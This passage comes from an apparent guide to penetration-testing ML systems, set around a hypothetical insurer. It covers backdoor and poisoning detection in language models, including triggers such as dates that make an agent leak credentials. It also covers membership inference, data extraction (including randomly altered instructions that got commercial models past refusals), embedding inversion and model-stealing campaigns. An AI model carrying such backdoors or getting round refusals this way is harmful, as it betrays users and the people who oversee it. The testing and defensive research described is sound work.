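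But the 41 models differed mainly in size and training method, and all had learned to produce the same sentence in response to the same trigger. The false-alarm result is even weaker evidence, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 2% of clean models would have a 77% chance of flagging none of 13. If someone ran that scanner on a public collection of 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, it would catch about nine of the ten and raise about 200 false alarms.

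Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several. It requires the model's files, so the insurer can't scan its rented model, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Other backdoors have no fixed phrase to recover:

- *Topic.* *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs had anything to do with it. This tested the idea behind Microsoft's first step, with different sampling, and not the complete scanner.
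- *Length.* In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a model leaked its system prompt once the input passed about 64 tokens, whatever the words were.
- *Date.* One agent in *SilentCall* sent credentials to an attacker only if the system date was in 2026. The user received the same reply either way, so a tester who read only the replies would have noticed nothing.

These examples suggest tests that need no access to the weights. The insurer's testers can submit the same claim with different dates, lengths and subjects, and compare the tool calls. But they can only vary conditions they think of. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the meaning that triggers it. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models.

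Testers can also look for a trigger by trying every word. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens on roughly 150 prompts per model and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. This shows that the ranking can pick out a trigger on the list, but they had added it themselves, and a tester might not have thought to include it. The sweep takes 3.6 million runs per model, and covering every pair of those tokens would take 24,000 times as many. Gradient search, the method used to find jailbreak suffixes, never recovered a trigger and found ordinary jailbreaks instead.

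Some poisoning needs no trigger. A model might, for example, insert one company's name whenever it writes a product summary. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) look for such poisoning by comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. They find the three of 141 tasks on which the two models' token probabilities differ most. They then search for words that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and never in the original's.

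The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 in which the poisoning worked at least 60% of the time. It flagged one of 30 clean models, because that model had learned to write "make sure" often. The method depends heavily on the list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, 100 of the 108 poisoned models were classified as clean.

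### What TrojAI found about unfamiliar backdoors

The largest test of backdoor detectors so far is TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams built detectors using example models, and evaluators then ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen. In the round on models that detect malware in PDF files, one approach reached an AUC of 0.99, meaning that it rated a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one 99% of the time.

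Backdoor detectors often performed worse when the kind of backdoored model changed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which evaluators took detectors from three rounds on image classifiers and ran them on the other rounds' models. One team's detectors did well on the models from December 2020 but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's did well on the February models but poorly on both earlier sets. A third team's detectors became more general with practice, and its last ones worked well on two sets and reasonably on the third. All three rounds involved the same task, so performance fell even without a move from images to text.

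Some detectors had also memorised their examples. Several early entries from the third team scored very well on the models used to build them but badly on models withheld from the team. A buyer should therefore ask a scanner's vendor for results on a type of trigger that the vendor left out during development.

The programme compared two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar clean models for comparison. Trigger reconstruction takes much more computing time but was probably more successful, especially as models grew. Reese and colleagues consider the older methods obsolete for today's large language models. Microsoft's results look more encouraging, but only for backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase.

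TrojAI's evaluators also found "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns without any attacker. A classifier that has seen cows only on grass may label anything on grass a cow. The insurer's grader might learn that photos taken on a workshop lift show severe damage. A claimant could exploit a planted trigger or a natural trojan, so both belong in the report. Because natural trojans exist, a small reconstructed trigger doesn't prove that someone tampered with the data.

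### Planting marked examples in the pipeline

Unlike someone who downloads a finished model, the insurer can test its own data checks. The testers register an invented garage on a copy of the training system and upload 400 photos of lightly damaged cars. Each photo shows a car with a small printed sticker and comes with an invoice describing severe damage. The testers record a hash of every file so they can find and remove the photos afterwards.

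They then follow the photos through each check. Suppose 60 of the 400 reach the training set. To find out whether that is enough, the testers train throwaway graders with 50, 100, 150 and 200 marked photos, several times each. They also train graders on the same photos and invoices without the stickers, because otherwise they might mistake the general effect of inflated invoices for a backdoor. They show every grader new photos of light damage, with and without the sticker, and measure how much the sticker raises the grade.

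If the backdoor needs 150 photos and 15% get through, a garage has to upload about 1,000. How serious an obstacle this is depends on how many photos a garage normally sends and how many months it can spread them over. The insurer should also try to trace the 60 photos back to the garage that supplied them, since it would have to do this after a real attack.

The testers should repeat the exercise with severely damaged cars, stickers and accurate invoices. A check that compares each photo with its invoice would catch many of the mislabelled examples but none of these. Text filters can also miss poisoned data. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes a way to teach a language model a secret response that never appears in its training data, so searching the data for that response would find nothing. The model's benchmark scores did not change significantly, but someone who knew the secret response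 could detect it in the trained model with a statistical test.

### Files that run code and checks of origin

A downloaded model can also contain code that attacks the computer loading it. Some file formats, including Python's pickle, can store instructions along with the weights, and loading the file may run them. Microsoft treats this as ordinary malware, with malware scanners and conventional software security as the first defence. Formats such as safetensors prevent this by storing only numbers and descriptive data, but the numbers themselves can still contain a backdoor. Some models also come with separate program files that the loading software may run if a setting allows it.

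The insurer's testers can make a harmless model file that writes a marker to disk or contacts a server they own when someone loads it. They submit it through the route developers use for downloaded models. The test fails if the marker appears anywhere outside an isolated machine. If a scanner rejects the file, they should still check the isolation with the scanner switched off, because a real attacker's file may get past it.

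Testers can also check whether the deployment system verifies a model's origin. A hash shows whether a file has changed since the hash was recorded, and a digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file. To test these checks, they can change one byte of a model, sign it with the wrong key, submit an outdated version, or publish it internally under a name one letter different from the real one. The system should reject all of these. The signature also needs to cover the accompanying files, since an attacker who can't change the weights might change the code that prepares the model's inputs.

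A model with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor. If the garage's photos had already poisoned the damage grader, the insurer would sign the backdoored version itself. The insurer therefore also needs a record of which photos, starting weights and training code produced each version. Testers can check that record by choosing a deployed model and asking the insurer to rebuild it from the listed parts. Small numerical differences between the two models are normal, but a missing batch of photos or an unexplained starting model is a finding.

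## Testing for leaks of training data and copying of the model

Training data can also leak from a finished model. Researchers call it memorisation when training stores details of a single example in the model's weights instead of a pattern that many examples share. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, in which the model reproduces the stored material in its output. A model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

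A model may have to memorise some of its training data to be accurate, especially rare records, which are therefore often the most exposed to leaks. For example, if the insurer's training set contains only one photo of a hail-damaged vintage car, the damage grader may have to memorise that photo to grade similar cars correctly.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Someone with a copy of a customer's accident photo could use the damage grader to find out whether that customer had filed a claim.

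The simplest membership inference attack guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model's loss on it is low. This works badly because some records are easy. Any competent damage grader has a low loss on a clear photo of a crushed bonnet, whether or not it trained on that photo.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, correct for difficulty with the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA:

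1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of similar data, so that about half of them train on any given record.
2. Run every reference model on the record and note its confidence p in the correct label. Convert p to φ = log(p/(1 − p)), because these values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Compute the mean μ and variance σ² of φ for the models that trained on the record ("in"), and separately for those that did not ("out").
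4. Query the target model and compare how well the two curves explain its value of φ:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

Here N is the height of the bell curve at φ. A high Λ suggests that the record was in the training data.

Suppose φ for an unusual photo averages 6 among the "in" models and 3 among the "out" models, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The insurer's grader gives 5.5, a confidence of 99.6%. Λ is then e³, or about 20, which is fairly strong evidence of membership. For an easy photo, the averages might be 6 and 5.8. The same confidence then gives a Λ of about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way.

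The attack uses the same reference models for every record, so testing more records doesn't require training more models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models for most datasets. Their small image classifiers took six minutes each to train, so training 256 takes about a day. A version that needs less computation trains only "out" models in advance and checks whether the target's confidence is surprisingly high. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified at most 20% fewer members than the full attack with the same number of models.

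The insurer's testers need photos that the grader did not train on but that come from the same source as its training photos. The easiest way to get them is to set some aside at random before training. For routine monitoring between tests, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) suggests tracking the ratio of the model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. This ratio is closely related to LiRA's success, and testers can measure it without running an attack.

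### Why average accuracy misleads

The true-positive rate is the share of members that an attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. Researchers long reported average accuracy instead, which can make a useless attack look good. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first harms anyone's privacy.

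Real attacks differ in the same way. These are results for a classifier of small images from the CIFAR-10 collection:

| Attack | Average accuracy | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Attack on outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The loss threshold gets its accuracy from identifying non-members, which have unusually high losses. Of the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which it ranks as most likely to be members, only 48% were members.

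False positives matter so much because most records an attacker might check are not in the training data. Suppose an attacker has a million photos, of which 1,000 are members. With a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack flags 50 members and about 1,000 non-members, so about 95% of the photos it flags are non-members. With a false-positive rate of 0.001%, it would flag the same 50 members but only about ten non-members.

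### What the rates imply about differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the result of training. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means strong privacy. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of records.

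To connect this to membership inference, let S be all the models for which the attacker would answer "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of landing in S is the true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate. It follows that

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

If an attack achieves a true-positive rate of 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and δ is negligible, e^ε must be at least 50, so ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. If a developer claimed an ε of 1 for that procedure, either the claim would be wrong or the code would contain a mistake.

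This calculation ignores sampling error. If the testers used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the 0.1% false-positive rate comes from only ten false alarms. Allowing for the uncertainty in both rates lowers the bound to about 3.2 at 95% confidence. The bound also depends on where the testers set the threshold. LiRA's 8.4% true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives implies an ε of at least 4.4, while its 2.2% at 0.001% on the same kind of model implies at least 7.7. The higher bound is harder to measure because 0.001% of 25,000 non-members is a quarter of one false alarm.

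An attack can show only that ε is at least a certain size. A failed attack sets no upper limit on ε, because a better one might succeed. The definition of ε also covers only one record at a time, so if a customer contributed ten photos, the effective ε for that customer could be ten times as high.

### Membership tests that detected dates

Membership inference on large language models seemed to work for several years, partly because of how researchers built the tests. People who download a model seldom have a random sample of documents that its developer held out of training, so they assembled a substitute afterwards. The WikiMIA benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. These can often be told apart by vocabulary alone, since an article about COVID-19 can't date from 2016.

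*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that classifiers which never queried a language model beat the published attacks on datasets whose members and non-members differ in date, topic or style. On WikiMIA, a classifier that used only the words in each article identified 94.7% of members at a 5% false positive rate. The apparent success of the published attacks could therefore have come entirely from these differences.

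Careful cleaning doesn't always solve this. The MIMIR benchmark removed non-members that overlapped with the training data, but did not apply the same filter to the members. This made the two groups different, and in some versions of the benchmark a word-based classifier could tell them apart with an AUC of up to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses models saved partway through training. If the developers shuffled the training data, the documents before and after that point are statistically alike, but the saved model has seen only the earlier ones. Blind classifiers fell to chance on this data, as they should. Six published attacks also scored close to chance on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. The design requires the saved models, the training data and its exact order, which most developers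 don't release.

None of the six attacks trains a full set of reference models, so stronger attacks might still work. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models at a time. When each model trained once on the recommended amount of data for its size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, which is clearly better than chance but far from reliable. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA most confidently classified as members of one model's training data, 713 were members, compared with about 500 for random guesses.

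Repeating the training data made the attack stronger. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. Longer records and records that the model saw late in training were also more exposed. Model size had no simple effect when the amount of data grew with the model, but larger models leaked more when they all trained on the same dataset.

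An outsider therefore has little chance of identifying ordinary documents in a large model's main training data. A company that fine-tunes a model with several passes over a few thousand customer letters is probably more exposed. It also has the resources to train the reference models. Before any attack, testers should run a blind classifier on their members and non-members, and discard the dataset if the classifier can tell them apart.

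### Canaries

An auditor who can add records to the training data doesn't have to guess which ones are members. A canary is a record that the auditor invents and plants to see how much of it the model retains. *The Secret Sharer* (2019), by Carlini, Liu and colleagues, introduced a measure called exposure for canaries that contain a random code:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

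Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a language model on old claim letters, and the testers add a letter from an invented customer with a random six-digit code. After training, the testers rank all million possible codes by the probability the model assigns to each. If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9. A code that never appeared in training would score about 1.4 on average. The testers can plant other codes 1, 10 and 100 times each to measure how much repetition it takes for the model to memorize them.

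Canaries can also give a lower bound on ε from a single training run, using a method that Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski described in 2023. In a simple version, the auditor prepares 1,000 canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor picks the 100 canaries for which the model's output gives the clearest signals and guesses whether each was included. If the procedure satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If 90 of the 100 guesses are right, the estimated lower bound on ε is ln 9, or about 2.2. Allowing for sampling error reduces the bound to 1.6.

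Canaries are usually stranger than real records, so a model tends to memorise them more easily. This makes them useful for testing the worst case, but they exaggerate the danger to a typical customer. Planting them also means changing the training pipeline, so testers should use a copy of it. Otherwise, the assistant might later call a real customer by an invented name.

### Extracting text from language models

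In the standard extraction test, a tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. At temperature 0, this can miss memorised text. Suppose the model gives 49 of the 50 correct tokens a probability near 100%, but gives the remaining one 40% and a wrong token 60%. At temperature 0, it picks the wrong token every time. With random sampling, about 40% of attempts produce the whole passage.

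Hayes and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of producing the next 50 tokens of even the most extractable of the 713 training examples that LiRA had identified. Membership can therefore be detectable even when extraction is impractical, so a test report should treat the two as separate findings.

Text that appears many times in the training data is easier to extract. In 2021, researchers generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 were. Some contained names and contact details. In 2023, another team used simple, repetitive prompts to extract more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that later studies consistently found that extraction increases with model size and repetition.

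Books are an extreme case because the internet contains many copies and quotations of popular ones. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and checked whether each continued roughly correctly. If so, they kept asking for more, then counted only long passages that nearly matched the original. Two models refused at first. For these, the team made random changes to the spelling and layout of the instruction until one version worked. The best runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* gave these results:

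| Model | Versions of the instruction needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No changes needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No changes needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The team used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank their overall risk. Most experiments on the eleven in-copyright books recovered 10% or less, and the team had mainly chosen books that another model was already known to have memorised. The study shows that safeguards in 2025 did not reliably prevent extraction of heavily repeated text, but it gives little reason to think that anyone could extract a letter that appeared only once in the training data.

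### How much text counts as evidence

A model can produce a common phrase without having memorised its source, so researchers usually count a match as *extraction* only if it is at least 50 tokens (about 37 words) long. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) used a looser measure to argue that fine-tuning makes commercial models reproduce most of a copyrighted book, up to 85–90%.

To get those figures, the researchers split each book into excerpts of a few hundred words and had a model summarise each one in detail. They then had the fine-tuned model write 100 passages from each summary. They counted any run of five words that matched text anywhere in the book as recovered. Cooper, who also co-wrote the study of the four commercial models, objects that five words are too few and that the summaries can leak the text being "extracted". The method also produces 30,000 passages for a book with 300 excerpts,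 about 100 times as much text as the book, which makes chance matches more likely.

The researchers tried to remove wording that appeared in the prompt. Fine-tuning on computer-generated stories barely raised the score, while fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels raised it a lot. This suggests that the prompts alone don't explain the result, though a model fine-tuned on literary prose may also produce more literary phrases by chance. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction, but disputes the claim that the models reproduce nearly whole books.

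Testers can help settle whether a match shows memorization by running a control experiment, in which they repeat the same procedure on text that the model can't have seen, such as an unpublished manuscript, and report both scores. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets out formally when a match is valid evidence, partly because courts now hear claims about memorization.

Personal data needs a different rule, because a telephone number is far shorter than 50 tokens. The rule should depend on how likely the model is to produce the text without having memorised it. A single guess has a one in ten billion chance of matching a random ten-digit number, so one correct number is strong evidence of memorisation if it was not in the prompt or a retrieved document. An email address that follows a regular pattern, such as firstname.lastname at a known company, is weak evidence,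 since the model could infer it from the pattern.

### Extracting images from diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To create a picture, it starts with random noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a text prompt. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so if many runs of one prompt produce nearly the same picture, the model has probably memorised that picture.

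In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures for each, as *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes. After filtering for repeated results and comparing them with the originals, they found about 100 near-copies, or roughly one for every 3,500 captions, even though they had chosen the images most likely to leak.

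Models without text prompts are harder to steer. The same team recovered 1,280 images, about 2.6% of the training set, from models trained on CIFAR-10. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that this required a searchable copy of the training set and several models trained on different parts of it. An internal auditor has both, but an outsider usually has neither.

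Newer attacks search for training images more directly. In *MGE*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a membership classifier to steer each generated picture towards images that the model probably trained on, and extracted hundreds of them. Small, specialised datasets may be the most exposed. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) cites an earlier study in which models trained on a small set of blood-vessel scans leaked 59% of them, while models trained on a larger set of knee scans leaked 33%. Such leaks would defeat the purpose if a hospital published a model to avoid sharing its patients' scans.

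### Reconstructing faces and text

Model inversion reconstructs what a model has learned about a class, such as its typical appearance, rather than a particular training record. In a face-recognition model, each class may be a person, so the reconstruction can reveal that person's face.

In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart reconstructed faces from models trained to recognise 40 people from ten photos each. They started with a neutral image and repeatedly changed its pixels to raise the model's confidence in a chosen name. People then tried to match the reconstructions to a line-up of photos, and the most skilled of them picked the right person about 95% of the time.

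With modern networks, the same search tends to produce noise that the model confidently labels as a person, much like an evasion attack. Later methods therefore search only among images that a separate face generator G can produce:

maximise over z: log p(person | G(z))

Here z is the list of numbers from which the generator builds a face. This gives realistic results, but the generator may fill in details from the public photos it trained on, so the result can be a realistic picture of the wrong person. Testers should have a different recognition model, or people choosing from a line-up, judge the likeness. They should also check how often random generated faces of the same age and sex pass the same test.

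Embeddings can also leak the text they were computed from. The insurer's document index stores one of these lists of numbers for each chunk of a letter, and developers sometimes treat them as if they were encrypted. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), by Morris and colleagues, describes a method for reconstructing the text. A trained model guesses the text from its embedding, then repeatedly computes the embedding of its guess, compares it with the original and corrects the text. The method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. With a commercial embedding model and passages of up to 128 tokens, it recovered only about 8% exactly, but a partly wrong reconstruction can still reveal a name. In a set of clinical notes, the method recovered 89% of full names.

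The attacker needs the stored embeddings and the ability to query the model that produced them. To test this, the insurer's testers can index 200 invented letters, run the inversion and count how many names, addresses and policy numbers it recovers. If it recovers many, an attacker who steals the index can obtain much of the personal information in the letters.

### Copying a model through queries

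An attacker can also copy the model itself. A simple model may give away its exact parameters. Take a linear classifier with three inputs that returns its confidence p:

log(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Setting every input to 0 reveals b. Setting one input to 1 and the others to 0 reveals b plus that input's weight. Four queries therefore recover all four parameters. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues used equations like these to copy models from commercial prediction services.

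Large neural networks have far too many weights for this, so attackers usually collect suitable inputs, query the target and train a copy using its outputs as labels. Full probabilities help more than the label alone because they also show how close the model was to a different answer.

Testers should report the query budget together with the agreement, which is the share of new inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer. Accuracy is a poor substitute for agreement, because two models that are each right on 90% of photos may make their mistakes on different photos and agree on only 80%. Accuracy matters to a thief who wants a working product, but an attacker preparing an evasion attack needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the original. For that attacker, the most relevant measure is how many of the altered photos that fool the copy also fool the original.

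Agreement also needs to be compared with a baseline. Suppose a grader that the testers trained on public photos, without querying the insurer's grader, agrees with it on 70% of photos. If 10,000 queries raise this to 88%, the queries account for 18 percentage points. A script could collect that many answers in a day if the insurer offered instant repair estimates online. Running the same test on the rented language model would need the provider's consent, since providers generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models.

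### Recovering part of a production model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, showed that a few exact parameters of a large model can also leak. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers h by a matrix W to get a score for every token:

scores = W · h

If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and h has 2,000 entries, every answer is a list of 100,000 scores that is a linear combination of the same 2,000 columns of W. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 2,000 full lists will find that only 2,000 of them are linearly independent. This reveals the length of h, which some companies keep secret, and W up to an unknown linear transformation.

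Commercial services returned only a few token probabilities per query, but they also let customers raise the score of chosen tokens. The team used this to make each token appear in the results and reconstruct the full list of probabilities. They recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, and estimated that doing the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block or hinder the attack. The attack did not recover the earlier layers, which contain most of a large model's weights. Its main lesson for testers is to check which numbers a service returns and whether customers need them.

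### Copying on an industrial scale

In 2026 the main concern became copying a model's abilities by training on its answers. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It becomes an attack when someone does it secretly and without permission.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described much larger campaigns:

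| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Approximate daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

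DeepSeek's campaign was more intense than Moonshot's because its total, though smaller, covers a shorter period. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. A busy coding agent could legitimately generate the daily average of about 860 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account would have done little to stop this. A realistic test therefore has to spread its queries over many accounts to check whether the provider links them.

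These are one company's figures about its competitors, and outsiders can't check how it attributed the accounts. The US government made similar accusations in a September advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), which names six companies, including four of the five in the table. It describes billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies recommend that providers look for suspicious patterns of use, subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers and share information with each other. Testers should measure how often honest customers get altered answers by mistake.

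The campaigns also exposed other people's data. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. Some of those requests contained passwords and internal company documents. A customer's penetration test would not normally reveal this, because the forwarding happens on the provider's servers.

The exchange counts and the advisory don't show how closely any copy matches its original. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data that copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the three companies in the February report collected in total. Anthropic also found in its own experiments that distillation can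 bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A more informative test would train one copy on answers collected with the defences on and another on answers collected with them off, using the same budget and number of accounts, and then compare their capabilities.

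## Testing for bias, false answers and unreliable behaviour

A damage grader that gives lower grades to dents on dark cars does harm without any attacker, as does an assistant that tells a customer about a nonexistent deadline. Testers disagree about whether such failures belong in a penetration test. OWASP holds that security is not sufficient and that trustworthiness is the real objective, so its guide includes tests that involve no attacker. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose a narrower definition, under which neither failure is a penetration unless an attacker causes it, and they suggest leaving ordinary model failures to quality assurance.

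The narrow view keeps a security report focused and makes it clearer who has to fix what, but it works only if someone does the quality assurance. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The system flagged innocent customers, and staff confronted or banned some of them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, US regulators later barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. The failure involved no attacker, so a narrow test could have passed the system. The broad view would have covered this failure, but it spreads a fixed budget over more work, and measuring bias takes different skills from breaking into a payment tool.

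The two views agree when an attacker causes the failure. A dishonest garage could fill its invoices with false complaints about a rival so that the assistant delays claims from the rival's customers. For this reason, *On the Trustworthiness Landscape of State-of-the-art Generative Models* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests using attacks as stress tests of fairness. An attacker can also exploit a bias that nobody planted, as in face recognition.

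### Error rates by group in face recognition

A face matcher compares two photos and accepts them as the same person if their similarity score reaches a threshold. A false match occurs when it accepts photos of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) breaks down one algorithm's false matches by sex, age and country of birth. The threshold was meant to allow about 1 false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. An intruder with a stolen badge would therefore be much more likely to pass as its owner if both belonged to the last group. A spoof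 detector wouldn't stop this intruder, or one wearing the printed spectacle frames.

The chance of a false match rises when a system searches a whole database. If each comparison has a false match rate f and the database holds N people from the same group as the person being searched for, the chance of at least one false match is roughly N × f when that product is small. In an invented example from NIST, the database contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between the sexes. If the system searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who aren't in the database, it falsely matches about 200 of the women but only eight of the men, although women are the minority in the database.

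NIST also measured such searches directly, using a database of about 350,000 people from four regions. With one algorithm, East Asian women triggered false alarms about 200 times as often as East European women. The database contained more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave each search more chances of a false alarm. Dividing by the number of people in each group still leaves a roughly 60-fold difference. Another algorithm kept every group's rate within three times that of East European women, so buyers can avoid much of the problem through their choice of algorithm. Grother, who works on these evaluations at NIST, describes broad, lasting gains in one developer's accuracy between 2017 and 2026 and warns against using legacy algorithms. A client's installed version may be one of these.

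False non-matches and false matches often have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes many false non-matches to poor photography, such as underexposing dark-skinned people or setting the camera at the wrong height for someone very tall. False match rates differ between groups even when the photos are excellent, possibly because the training data contained too few people from some groups. Testers who find more false non-matches in one group should repeat the test with better lighting before attributing the difference to the algorithm.

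Testing a low false match rate takes many comparisons, but photos of only 1,000 different people form 499,500 pairs. The pairs aren't independent, because one person with a very common face can cause many of the false matches, so the confidence interval has to account for that. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches, which makes the system reject more genuine users in every group.

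The insurer can similarly break down its grader's errors by the car's colour, make and age. If the grader undervalues dents on black cars, an average over all cars could easily hide the error.

### Blur, weather and unfamiliar objects

Ordinary image damage and deliberately optimised changes need separate tests. The usual test for ordinary damage follows *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applied 15 kinds of damage, including motion blur, fog, sensor noise and heavy compression, at five strengths each. A standard network labelled about 76% of clean photos correctly, but only about 40% of the damaged ones. Results for each kind and strength are more useful than the average, because some kinds of damage may never occur where a system is used, such as snow in a car park.

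The insurer's testers would also record whether each error raises or lowers the grade. The grader is unreliable if blur does both equally often, but if blur mostly raises grades, a claimant who notices can exploit this by blurring every photo on purpose. The testers should also photograph some cars in real rain.

A classifier has to choose from its list of labels even when none fits, so a model that grades car damage for an insurer may label a photo of a sofa "severe damage" with 97% confidence. Testers check for this by mixing ordinary photos with unfamiliar ones and looking for a confidence threshold that separates them. Suppose a threshold of 80% keeps 95% of the ordinary car photos but also accepts 30% of motorcycle photos. The insurer then can't rely on confidence to catch motorcycle claims. Motorcycle photos are a better test than sofa photos because customers are more likely to submit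 them and motorcycles look more like cars.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the grades given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weight it by the bin's size:

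ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. For 1,000 photos, the grader might produce these results:

| Photos | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 3.0 points |
| 300 | 75% | 65% | 10 points | 3.0 points |
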